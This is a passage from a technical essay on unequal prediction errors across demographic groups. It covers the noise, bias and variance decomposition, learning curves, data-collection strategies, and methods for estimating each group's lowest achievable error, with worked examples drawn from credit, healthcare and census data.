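| Noise | Neither a richer model nor more examples helps | New variables, or more accurate measurement of the old ones |

More examples cannot lower the noise, and the remedies for bias and variance can work against each other. Chen and colleagues tried training a separate model for each group, which should reduce bias, but both groups' errors rose because each model had fewer people to learn from.

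Their Proposition 1 concerns two groups with different noise. No model can have the same expected error in both unless it has extra information, or more bias or variance than the Bayes-optimal predictor. To prove it, write each group's error as $N + B + V$ and suppose the two errors are equal. Then

$$N_B - N_A = (B_A - B_B) + (V_A - V_B).$$

The left side is not zero, so at least one bias or variance term must be nonzero, whereas all of them are zero for the Bayes-optimal predictor. In the two-group example, the lowest achievable squared errors are 0.09 for A and 0.21 for B, so equal errors require the combined bias and variance to be 0.12 higher in A than in B.

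*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) extends the point to any non-negative cost. If the groups' errors are equal, the overall error is at least the harder group's optimum, which for A and B means an error rate of 0.30 instead of 0.20. Than also argues that limited data make disparity unavoidable even when a perfect rule exists. The evidence for this is weaker. The theorem shows only that in the worst case the expected ratio of the groups' errors is at least one quarter, which does not rule out a ratio of one, or equality.

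The three parts are harder to separate for error rates, because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck about a noisy case. Suppose that at each value of $x$, one training set in ten leads the model to predict the less likely label. A's error is then $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.18$, and B's is $0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.34$. Enough extra examples would lower these errors to 0.10 and 0.30. Both groups would have lower errors, but the gap between them would grow from 0.16 to 0.20, so a developer who looked only at the gap would conclude that collecting more data had failed.

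### Correcting group B's records

Suppose groups A and B are in fact equally predictable. In both, the chance of a positive outcome is 0.1 when the true value of $x$ is 0 and 0.9 when it is 1. But a quarter of B's records, chosen at random, have the wrong value of $x$. Of 1,000 members of B recorded as $x=1$, 750 really have that value, and 675 of these have a positive outcome. The other 250 really have $x=0$, and 25 of them have a positive outcome. In total, 700 of the 1,000 have a positive outcome, which gives the same 0.7 as in the original example.

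B's optimal error is therefore 0.30 with the current records, and adding ten million more of the same quality would not lower it. Correcting the records would lower it to 0.10, the same as A's. Reversing some of A's predictions would also equalise the errors, but by raising A's to 0.30.

If a share $s$ of the records misstate $x$, with $s$ no larger than one half, the optimal error is

$$0.10\,(1-s) + 0.90\,s = 0.10 + 0.8\,s,$$

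so partial correction helps in proportion. Checking one person's record lowers the chance of a mistake about that person from 0.30 to 0.10. Five checks thus prevent one mistake on average, and checking pays if a mistake costs more than five checks.

The corrections have to include the records of the people the model will judge. Correcting only the training data would change nothing here, because the best rule is "predict $x$" with or without the misstatements, and a new person's record would still be wrong a quarter of the time. A developer also cannot discover the problem by analysing B's existing data, which look the same whether a quarter of the entries are wrong or B's outcomes really are harder to predict from $x$. To tell which is true, someone has to compare a sample of the entries with another source.

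### Learning curves

A developer who suspects variance can estimate what more examples would achieve by training on subsets of the existing data and plotting the error against their size. Chen and colleagues assume that, for large enough samples, each group's curve has the form

$$\mathrm{err}_a(n) = \alpha\, n^{-\beta} + \delta,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples from the group. The first term is the part that more data can remove. The second is the floor, made up of noise and whatever bias remains with unlimited data. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.10$, the error is 0.30 after 100 examples, 0.20 after 400 and 0.12 after 10,000. Two groups' curves can cross as many as twice, so a gap that closes as the data grow may open again.

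Chen and colleagues fitted such curves in three tasks. In one, a random forest used American census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The false negative rate was 44.8% for women and 38.8% for men, and the false positive rate was 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap in false negatives by 40%. Extrapolated to unlimited data, the fitted curves give a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and about 8 in false positives. The false positive gap is already about that size, so more examples would not narrow it. Separate estimates of noise also differ between men and women.

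Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps to find where new variables might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories could help, though they did not test this.

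The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients in five ethnic groups. Group size explained little of the difference in accuracy. Predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who were only 3% of the total, rather than for White patients, who were by far the largest group. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other", and the learning curves suggested that more examples would not lower them. Chen and colleagues recommend adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories instead. This is a reasonable inference from a flat curve, but they did not test whether adding those features lowers the error rates.

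Book reviews led to the opposite advice. A model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 reviews, of which only 18% were of books by women. Its squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Adding features lowered both errors but did not narrow the gap. Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the two numbers were equal. A linear model's error for women's books fell far below its error for men's, which showed that the original gap had come from the sample.

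The fitted floors in this task, 0.0011 and 0.0013, would mean that with enough reviews a model could guess ratings to within a few hundredths of a star. That is hard to believe, so the extrapolation probably goes too far, even if the observed improvement is real. Some curves do not have the assumed shape. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested learning curves on 265 datasets and found that about 14% of the curves either rose somewhere or fell unevenly. The share was 3.0% for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, which Chen and colleagues used, but 27.9% for simple neural networks.

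### When a group's own examples don't help

A shared model learns about each group from other groups' examples as well as that group's own. *Representation Matters* (2021) therefore fits each group's error as a function of both the group's sample size and the total sample size, whereas learning curves by group usually consider only the group's own sample size.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that already had some general training and trained them further, varying one group's share of the data from none to all while keeping the total fixed. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether the additional training included only older patients or none. For skin images, accuracy on one source of pictures was almost ten points lower when the additional training included none from that source. The groups that gained from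 having a larger share were not consistently those that were rare in the earlier data or that the model had predicted badly. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group needs its own examples when the model's internal representations of its members are very different from those of other people. They prove a version of this for when developers retrain only the model's last layer.

A hospital that has already used all its own records to train a model may add records from other hospitals. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) warn in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that this can lower accuracy for the worst-off group, because the new patients differ from the old ones. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) measured this effect in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using data from 12 American hospitals with intensive-care units. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000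 from another, and recorded the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. They then repeated the test with recalibration, which adjusts the model's scores to match observed frequencies.

| Patients | Best hospital to add | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2% | +0.6% | −4.1% |
| Black, recalibrated | +3.4% | +1.5% | −5.9% |
| White | +2.3% | +0.7% | −3.4% |
| White, recalibrated | +2.8% | +2.2% | +1.2% |
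| Other | +6.1% | +1.2% | −3.4% |
| Other, recalibrated | +8.7% | +0.1% | −13.0% |

Adding a hospital's data helped or hurt each group, depending on which hospital it was. Tan and colleagues conclude that careful selection combined with recalibration generally works best, in both good and bad cases, but their figures support this only for white patients. For Black patients and those recorded as "Other", recalibration made the worst case worse.

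Choosing the right hospital is also difficult. Picking the one with the most patients from the target group, the highest share of them, or the most similar patients did not reliably help. The best guide was whether the new data brought the group's share of positive predictions closer to its true share of positive outcomes. But a developer can check this only by training with each candidate hospital's data and comparing predictions with known outcomes, and it would then be simpler to compare accuracy directly.

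### The same measurement error for everyone

In the corrected-records example, only B's records contained mistakes, but measurement error can produce unequal losses even when it is the same for everybody. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this can happen even with unlimited data and true features that determine the outcome exactly.

Suppose an exam score equals a student's knowledge plus a random error with a variance of 1, and the model has to estimate knowledge from the score. In a larger group, knowledge has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. In a group half that size, it has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The best single line for everyone is

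$$\text{prediction} = \tfrac{8}{11}\times\text{score} + \tfrac{6}{11}.$$

The slope is below 1 because an extreme score is partly luck, so the best prediction lies closer to the overall mean of 2 than the score does. On average, these predictions are 0.55 too low for the smaller group and 0.27 too high for the larger one.

| Model | Squared error, larger group | Squared error, smaller group | Gap |
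|---|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Same slope, separate intercepts | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| A separate line for each group | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Separate lines, average of four scores | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Khani and Liang conclude that neither more data nor group-specific models solve the problem. In this example, separate lines greatly lower both errors, but a gap remains because knowledge varies more in the smaller group, so an inexact score leads to larger errors there. Using group membership also has a drawback, because with separate intercepts, two students with the same score receive predictions 1.8 points apart if they belong to different groups.

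Repeated measurement works better. If the errors are independent, averaging four scores cuts the error variance to a quarter and nearly closes the gap. Repetition also helps group B. If two clerks independently record $x$ and each is wrong a quarter of the time, their entries will disagree for 37.5% of people, and this rate can be used to estimate how unreliable the records are. Using the majority of three such entries would lower B's error from 0.30 to 0.225. Repetition does not help with an error that recurs every time, such as an exam question that one group misreads.

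### Spending a sampling budget

A developer who can choose whom to sample might spend the budget on the group with the highest error. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, gave an algorithm for this, with a guarantee. In each round, the algorithm computes an upper estimate of every group's error that allows for small-sample uncertainty. It draws two people from the group with the highest estimate, adds one to the training set, keeps the other for measuring error, and retrains the model. It also samples every group a minimum number of times, because a method that always follows its current estimates can settle on the wrong mixture of groups.

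The gap between the worst group's error and its minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sampling budget, and Shekhar and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. On face photographs, the model was least accurate for Asian people, who made up only 14% of the images. Adaptive sampling improved the worst group's accuracy faster than sampling groups equally or at their natural rates. On census income data, every method ended at about 80.5% accuracy for white men, the worst-predicted group, and a linear model trained on white men alone does no better.

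That result points to a weakness. The guarantee assumes group-balanced inputs, but the inputs for A and B are skewed, since B has the higher error under every useful model. With errors of 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B, the sampler would keep collecting B's records long after they had stopped making a difference.

Shekhar and colleagues tested this kind of waste on artificial data in which one group's accuracy reached a low ceiling after a few examples, while the other's could keep improving. The basic algorithm kept sampling the first group. When they added a term that favours groups whose accuracy has been rising as their examples accumulate, accuracy stayed about the same for the worst-off group and was four points higher for the other. So the original sampler does waste examples on irreducible error, at least in this one artificial case. A developer who looked only at the largest group error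 would not notice, because that error is about the same for both versions. Sampling by excess error would avoid the waste more directly, but it requires an estimate of each group's optimum.

*Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on predicting people's movements, uses a simpler safeguard. Its sampling rule gives priority to groups with low accuracy and few examples, so a group's priority falls as its sample grows, even if its accuracy does not improve.

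Noisy outcomes can still be a good reason to sample a group more heavily, because they make its pattern harder to learn. Fallah and colleagues derive a sampling rule for linear models when the developer already knows how the features are distributed. A group gets more examples if its errors count for more, its outcomes are noisier, or its features matter more to the objective. As in ordinary survey sampling, if the estimation loss is $V_A/n_A + V_B/n_B$, the best split is proportional to $\sqrt{V_A}$ and $\sqrt{V_B}$, so a group with nine times the $V$ should supply three times the examples. If the developer must also learn the distribution of the features, and the groups need very different models, Fallah and colleagues recommend sampling the groups about equally.

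Examples from different sources may also differ in price. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) studies a buyer with a fixed budget and several sources, each with its own mix of groups. It recommends buying the data with the largest effective sample size, a measure of how informative the data are about the population of interest. The source with the cheapest records may not be the best if it mostly contains people the buyer already knows enough about.

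### Better variables in lending and taxation

Once a model fits each group well, only better information about people can lower its errors further. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, suggest that models are sometimes close to this point. They separate discrimination inherent in the data from discrimination introduced while developing the model, and find that existing methods already remove most of the discrimination from model development on standard tabular datasets. Those methods left much more room for improvement when the data had missing values.

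In credit scoring, the data seem to be the main obstacle to equal accuracy. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined the credit reports of 50 million American consumers with mortgage and demographic records. A widely used score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Training separate models for each group, or giving the groups different weights, barely narrowed this gap, even with hundreds of features and advanced methods. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or a short history, explained about half of the gap.

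Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for everyone. Disparities in approval rates shrank by up to half, and nearly half of the additional approvals among minority applicants went to people whom lenders had wrongly rejected. The simulation did not address how to obtain the missing information. People who are refused loans do not build up a record of repayment, so later lenders also know little about them. More records like the existing ones would not break this cycle. Lenders would need other evidence about the same people, perhaps rent payments, and an equal-error requirement could encourage them to look for it.

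American property taxes provide more direct evidence about adding variables. Assessors often know little about a house beyond its size and age, so their estimates fall too close to the local average, just as the predicted exam results did. Owners of cheap houses therefore pay too much tax and owners of expensive ones too little. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used 26 million sales to test whether more information would reduce both the errors and this bias.

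| Information added | Counties tested | Significant change in both measures | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| More details of each property | 2,059 | 908 | 907 |
| Public census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 |

Where the added information clearly changed both accuracy and fairness, the two almost always improved together. But this information clearly changed both in only a minority of counties, and the census data did so in only 15% of counties. Smith and colleagues also measure fairness across house prices, not as a gap in error between social groups, so their results don't show that new variables usually narrow such gaps.

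Not every correction helps the people who need it. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments about four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real mistakes, but mostly for expensive houses that assessors had valued too highly. Appeals can therefore make assessments more accurate overall while shifting more of the tax onto cheaper homes.

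### Cost, privacy and chance

Smith and colleagues' census data are free, but using them still takes staff and expertise. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used regression models, and about a fifth of respondents cited limits on budget or skills. Medical tests cost money for every patient and may be unpleasant or risky. A small pilot can show whether a new variable is worth collecting from everyone. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) treats buying records for more people and buying more variables as one decision, which suits a developer who doesn't know whether variance or noise is the larger problem.

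Another way to save money is to collect extra features only from people whose predictions they would change. A clinic might order a second test only when the first is inconclusive. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) presents one method for choosing the next feature for each person, and warns that someone could use the same technique to harvest personal data for targeted misinformation.

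Better measurement can conflict with privacy in ordinary use too. If A's records are already accurate, only members of B have to answer more questions or submit more documents to get equally accurate predictions. They may reasonably see that as a burden, especially when the institution asking has treated them badly before. Neighbourhood statistics require nothing from individuals, but they are less informative about any one person.

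Privacy protection during training can also make the data less useful. Differentially private training limits each person's influence on the model and adds random noise, so that nobody can infer much about an individual from the model. This conflicts with improving the worst group's accuracy, which usually means giving its members more influence. Cairney-Leeming and Sanyal (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, ease this conflict by adjusting how often the algorithm samples each group and how tightly it limits that group's influence. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy.

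Some developers choose data for reasons other than lowering error. *FairBED* (2026) simulates a case where group membership directly affects the outcome and other features reveal the group. Its method tries to avoid acquiring data that would teach the model the link between group and outcome. That may be the right choice if using group membership is objectionable in itself, but it gives up information that would help predict the outcome.

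Even with unlimited money and consent to collect data, some error would remain. A borrower may default because an employer closes a year after the loan, which no record available on the day of the decision would have shown. If such events are more common in one group, that group's lowest achievable error will be higher however good the data. Blattner and Nelson think that part of the gap they could not explain, which was concentrated among applicants with no past defaults, may come from such events. Differences in how lenders report defaults may account for some of the rest, and better reporting could fix those differences.

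## How can a group's lowest achievable error be estimated?

A developer has to know a group's lowest achievable error to tell whether the group needs better data or a better model. The examples so far stated each person's chances, so we could calculate this error directly. Real records contain only outcomes, so they show whether a borrower defaulted but not that the borrower had a 30% chance of defaulting.

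### Training error is too low and test error too high

Suppose some members of group B share the same features and each has a 0.3 chance of a positive outcome, so the lowest achievable error for them is 0.30. A developer who doesn't know this trains a rule that predicts whichever outcome is more common among them. The table gives the rule's average error on the people it was trained on and on new people with the same features.

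| People with the same features | Error on the training data | Error on new people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The training error is too low because the rule fits chance variation in the training data, and the test error is too high because the rule sometimes predicts the less likely outcome. With one binary feature and 1,000 records, there are about 500 people at each value, and counting outcomes at each value will usually estimate B's lowest achievable error to within 0.03. With a hundred features, almost everyone has a unique combination, as in the first row, and the two errors only place B's lowest achievable error between 0 and 0.42.

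Estimates of the lowest achievable error are least accurate for small groups, and whether they are too low or too high depends on the method. Suppose two groups have a true optimum of 0.30, but one has 25 people for each combination of features and the other has 3. Training error puts the smaller group's optimum at 0.21, which overstates its excess error by 0.09. Test error puts the optimum at 0.39, so a model that serves the group badly may seem to have no excess error. Chance adds to the inaccuracy, since with only 100 test cases a true error of 0.30 can easily be measured as anything from 0.21 to 0.39.

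### No guaranteed speed

Could a cleverer method avoid the problem? Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that none can promise to get close at any particular speed unless the developer assumes something about the data. Let $\hat L_n$ be any estimate of the Bayes-optimal error $L^*$ from $n$ records, and let $a_n$ be any sequence that falls to zero, however slowly. Then there is a distribution of features and outcomes for which

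$$E\,|\hat L_n - L^*| \ge a_n \quad \text{for infinitely many } n.$$

For example, a developer might have 1,000 records with features that can take ten million equally likely values, which leaves a 95% chance that no two records match. If a coin toss fixed the outcome for each value in advance, a perfect rule exists and the lowest achievable error is 0. If a fresh toss decides each person's outcome, the lowest achievable error is 0.5. Without matching records, the developer can't tell these cases apart. A much larger sample would distinguish them, but the same problem would arise for that sample if the features could take enough additional values.

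However, some learning methods approach the lowest achievable error for every distribution as the amount of data grows, although the developer can't know when they are close. Stone proved this convergence in 1977, as Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi recount in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*.

Guaranteeing how quickly an estimate improves with more data requires an assumption, usually that people with similar features have similar chances of the outcome. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) proves that, under such an assumption and for large samples, its estimator's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2\gamma/(\gamma+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of records, $d$ the number of features and $\gamma$ a measure of smoothness. If $\gamma=1$, halving the estimate's typical error takes four times as much data with one feature and 1,024 times as much with nine.

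### Bounds from the nearest neighbour

The best-known bounds come from the nearest neighbor rule, which predicts for each person the outcome of the most similar person on record. *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) related this rule's error, $E$, to the lowest achievable error when data are unlimited.

With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour has practically the same features, and therefore the same chance $\eta$ of a positive outcome. The rule is wrong when the two people's outcomes differ, which has probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. Let $m$ be the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, so that the optimum is the average of $m$ over the group and the rule's error is the average of $2m(1-m)$. Because $m$ is at most one half, $2m(1-m)$ is at least $m$, and so $E$ is at least the optimum. And because $m(1-m)$ is a concave function, its average is at most its value at the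 average $m$, which gives $E \le 2\,\mathrm{err}^*_a(1-\mathrm{err}^*_a)$. Solving for the optimum,

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2E}}{2} \;\le\; \mathrm{err}^*_a \;\le\; E.$$

The rule's error is 0.18 in group A and 0.42 in group B, so the lowest achievable error is between 0.10 and 0.18 for A and between 0.30 and 0.42 for B. In this example it equals the lower limit in both groups, because $m$ is the same for every member of a group. If 36% of a group's outcomes were coin tosses and the rest were certain, $E$ would also be 0.18, but the lowest achievable error would equal the upper limit, 0.18.

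The upper limit is much more reliable than the lower one. It is the error of an existing rule, and the best possible rule can do no worse, so it holds for any amount of data, apart from luck in the test. The lower limit holds only if neighbours are alike. If they aren't, the rule makes extra mistakes, $E$ rises, and the lower limit can rise above the true optimum. With 1,000 records from the world of fixed outcomes, the rule would be wrong about half the time, so the formula would put the optimum at about 0.5 when it is 0.

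### Two intervals for the same men

Chen and colleagues estimated the noise for men and women in Adult, the census dataset they used to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They used nearest neighbours and two measures of the distance between the features of high and low earners.

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
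| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |

The first row agrees with Cover and Hart's formula up to rounding, but Chen and colleagues took a vote among five neighbours, which allows slightly tighter limits. A bound from Devroye's *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* (1981) puts the lower limits at about 0.11 for men and 0.04 for women, so the choice of formula matters little.

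The nearest-neighbour and Bhattacharyya intervals don't overlap for either sex. For each sex, both should contain the same number, so at least one must be wrong. The inequalities are sound, but their inputs are estimated from limited data. The Bhattacharyya interval is probably the worse one, because people often compute the Bhattacharyya distance as if the features followed a bell curve, and most of the 105 features here are yes/no entries. That interval would also mean that some model could avoid about four fifths of the mistakes that Chen and colleagues' random forest made about men, though they found similar results with logistic regression and decision trees. Still, the nearest-neighbour lower limit may be too high, because close neighbours are scarce with 105 features.

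The two intervals lead to opposite diagnoses. The random forest's error for men is about 0.19. If the optimum is at least 0.10, at most 0.09 of that is excess error. If the optimum is at most 0.04, at least 0.15 is excess error, and the developer should look for a better model before collecting new variables. The Bhattacharyya intervals also don't show which sex has the higher optimum.

A higher optimum for men also would not mean that the census describes men less well. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women earned over $50,000, so predicting a low income for everybody gives errors of about 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women. The random forest removed about a third of those mistakes for men and about a quarter for women. The Mahalanobis limit for women, 0.13, is useless because predicting a low income for everybody already gives a lower error.

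### Tests where the answer is known

Simulations can show how far off such estimates are, because their designers know the true optimum. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, compared several estimators on four arrangements of two classes, from simple clusters to nested spheres, with about 2,500 runs per setting. The nearest-neighbour estimator did best overall. Getting 95% of the estimates to fall within a range of five percentage points took at least 1,000 people with each outcome, and 2,500 once there were four features.

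In one of Wheat and colleagues' tests, with 20 features and 1,000 people per class, the middle 95% of the nearest-neighbour lower limits ran from 9.6 points below the true optimum to 5.0 points above it. *Meta learning of bounds on the Bayes classifier error* (2015) reports that the estimated lower limits from other bounds also often rose above the true optimum when samples were small. Adult contains only about 1,100 high-earning women and has 105 features. The comparison with Wheat and colleagues' test is rough, since they used equal numbers from each class, but it gives little reason to trust an interval as narrow as 0.04 to 0.07.

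### Asking several people about each case

A different approach avoids the features altogether. If a developer knew each person's chance of a positive outcome, $c_i$, the optimum would be easy to estimate:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\{c_i,\, 1-c_i\}.$$

In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the lowest achievable error from soft labels, which give each case's chance of being positive. With 1,000 people, the estimate is within about 0.02 of the truth 95% of the time, however many features there are. Soft labels are difficult to obtain, but one way is to ask several annotators to label each case and use the share who answer "positive".

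These shares have the same bias as the training errors in the first table, with annotators in place of people. With one annotator per case, the estimated optimum is 0. If three annotators' answers followed the true chances, the estimates would be 0.09 for group A and 0.21 for group B. The estimated gap between the optima would then be 0.12, while the true gap is 0.20.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that this bias can only lower the estimate. With $m$ annotators per case, it shrinks like $1/m$ for clear cases but only like $1/\sqrt{m}$ for cases where both labels are equally likely. They applied their bound to CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, after grouping the photographs into animals and other things. The earlier bound allowed a bias of up to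 0.557, and theirs allows less than 0.003.

Ishida and colleagues can remove the bias completely if someone also states which answer is more likely for each case. But anyone who could do that would already have the ideal rule, and could estimate the lowest achievable error by counting that rule's mistakes.

Using enough annotators solves the statistical problem, but their uncertainty may not match the uncertainty in the outcomes. On CIFAR-10, Ishida and colleagues found that an image model had a lower error than the estimated optimum, which should be impossible if the estimate is correct. The original labels came from searches for full-size pictures, whereas the 50 annotators saw only shrunken copies and disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against the annotators' own answers, its error was about equal to the estimated optimum or slightly above it.

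This is a serious limitation for decisions about people. A loan has only one outcome, and adding annotators can't repeat it. If loan officers have little experience with one group's records, they may disagree more about its members, which would make the group's lowest achievable error look higher than it is.

### Using a model's scores as chances

Putting a trained model's scores into the same formula can make the estimate too low, because neural networks are often overconfident, with scores too close to 0 and 1. Ishida and colleagues saw this in three of four simulations.

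Calibrating the scores isn't enough to fix this. For the equally large groups A and B, the best shared score is always 0.2 or 0.8. It is calibrated for the two groups together, but the formula then gives an error of 0.20 for each group, when the correct values are 0.10 and 0.30. Calibration within each group prevents that mistake, but the formula still gives only the error of predicting whichever outcome the score rates as more likely. Ushio and colleagues point out that if everybody has a calibrated score of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 even if the lowest achievable error is 0.

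One method, isotonic calibration, provably works if the scores rank people correctly. It sorts people by score and replaces the scores with the non-decreasing sequence closest to the actual outcomes. The guaranteed limit on its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of people. To compare groups, the ranking must be correct within each one, which is a demanding condition because the model may perform badly for one of them.

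Ushio and colleagues also tested ten calibration methods on six real datasets. They added known amounts of random error to the labels and checked whether each estimate of the lowest achievable error changed as it should. Isotonic calibration was among the best three methods on five of the datasets. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, was among the best three on all six, although no theorem yet explains why it does so well.

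One of the datasets came from a machine-learning conference and used reviewers' average scores as rough estimates of each paper's chance of acceptance. Ishida and colleagues had earlier estimated from such scores that even an ideal predictor would misjudge 7% to 10% of papers, depending on the year. But that is the lowest error achievable from the average scores alone, and someone who also read the papers might do better.

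### When the model class is too weak

The error of the best model in a class is easier to estimate than the Bayes-optimal error, but it overstates a group's lowest achievable error if the models in the class are too simple to fit that group's data well.

Suppose group E has two yes/no features, and all four combinations are equally common. The chance of a positive outcome is 0.9 if the features differ and 0.1 if they are the same. The ideal rule predicts "positive" when they differ and has an error of 0.10. A linear model can get at most three of the four combinations right, so its lowest error is

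$$\frac{0.1+0.1+0.1+0.9}{4} = 0.30.$$

A developer who considers only linear models will find that the best one for E has an error of 0.30, the same as B's. Excess error is then zero in both groups, and relative improvement is 100%. The developer might well conclude that both groups need better data. That would be right for B, but E only needs a two-level decision tree.

The term "irreducible error" can hide the problem. In one of their settings, Han and colleagues use it for a group's lowest error within the chosen class, even though a richer class might reduce that error. More records don't help either, because a linear model's learning curve for E levels off at 0.30. Even with a flexible class, it is hard to predict where such a curve will level off. When Chen and colleagues simulated data with known noise, curves fitted to smaller samples estimated that noise unreliably.

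### Estimating the optimum during training

Agarwal and Zhang's original method for minimax regret sets each group's target to the lowest training error that any model in the class reaches on that group. For a small group, this target tends to be too low, so the method gives the group too much weight. This probably happened with the small Swiss hospital in Konti and colleagues' test.

Zhang and colleagues use fresh samples instead. In their simpler method, the developer first trains a separate model for each group, then measures its loss on new people from that group, and finally trains the shared model with these losses as targets. Each stage needs the same number of samples, which the developer has to fix in advance.

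Their second method trains all the models at once and can stop at any time. In each round, it draws one person from every group and updates each group's own model and the shared model. The difference between the two models' losses on that person shows how far the group is from its target. Early on, the groups' own models are still poor, so the targets are too high and excess errors look too small. Suppose group D's lowest achievable error is 0.20, but its own model has only reached 0.22. A shared model with an error of 0.25 on group D would then seem to have an excess error of 0.03 instead of 0.05.

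The bias fades as the separate models improve. Zhang and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. When groups supply different numbers of samples, a variant gives each group a guarantee based on its own sample size, so a small group's result is less certain. The proofs require convex losses and a convex set of models, which excludes neural networks. The target is still the best model in the class, so if the class contains only linear models, more training would not show that group E could do better with another kind of model.

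### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor can show that a group's error is above its lowest achievable level by finding another model that makes clearly fewer mistakes on new members of the group. A two-level tree would show this for E. Chen and colleagues note that noise is the same for both models and cancels in the comparison, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate it. The comparison requires enough test cases but no assumptions about neighbours, annotators or rankings.

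Showing that a group's error can't be lowered with the present features is much harder. It requires a lower bound on the group's best achievable error, and the methods above provide one only under assumptions that the data may not be able to confirm. An auditor can instead train several flexible kinds of model, both on the group's data alone and on everyone's. If none does better than the audited model, that is good evidence for a large group with few features, but weak evidence for a group of 200 people, because flexible models may predict such a small group badly however low its achievable error is.

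To show that one group's lowest achievable error is higher than another's, an auditor needs a lower limit for the first group and an upper limit for the second. In the Adult data, women's lowest achievable error is at most about 0.07, because a real model achieves that. The claim that men's is at least 0.10 depends on close neighbours among 105 features. Men's incomes are probably harder to predict from these records, but the estimates don't prove it. An honest audit should report both the nearest-neighbour and Bhattacharyya intervals, because publishing only the first would largely clear the model and publishing only the second would blame it.

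## Can a group be wronged when its error is already at its optimum?

Suppose an audit establishes that no model using the recorded features could make fewer mistakes about group B, but B's error is still three times A's. If members of B complain, the developer can answer that no model could do better for them with those features. Whether that answer is good enough depends on why the groups differ and on who decided what to record about them.

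### Why the best models perform unequally

Pfohl and colleagues support a version of the developer's answer. They consider models that predict as well as possible from data that accurately represent the population, and they use causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) to describe how groups can differ. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the cases they study.

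Under covariate shift, features are distributed differently across groups, but patients with the same features have the same risk in every group. Suppose a hospital predicts which surgical patients will need intensive care. The chance of needing it is 10% for patients with normal kidney function and 60% for those with poor kidney function, in either group. In the first group 20% of patients have poor kidney function, and in the second 50% do. The best rule flags everyone with poor kidney function. Its error is 0.16 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, and its false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.31. The rule treats patients with the same kidney function alike, but its error is higher in the second group because more patients there have outcomes that are hard to predict.

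In an outcome shift, the same features carry different risks in different groups. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, discuss screening for diabetes, which benefits patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. A model that uses age and body mass index but not race would give a certain 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, although nearly 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening that they should expect to benefit from. Adding race and ethnicity corrects the scores but does not equalise the error rates. With one cutoff for everybody, the false negative rate is 1.7% for White patients and below 0.1% for Asian patients. (Age and weight probably differ between these groups as well, so the example is likely to mix an outcome shift with a covariate shift.)

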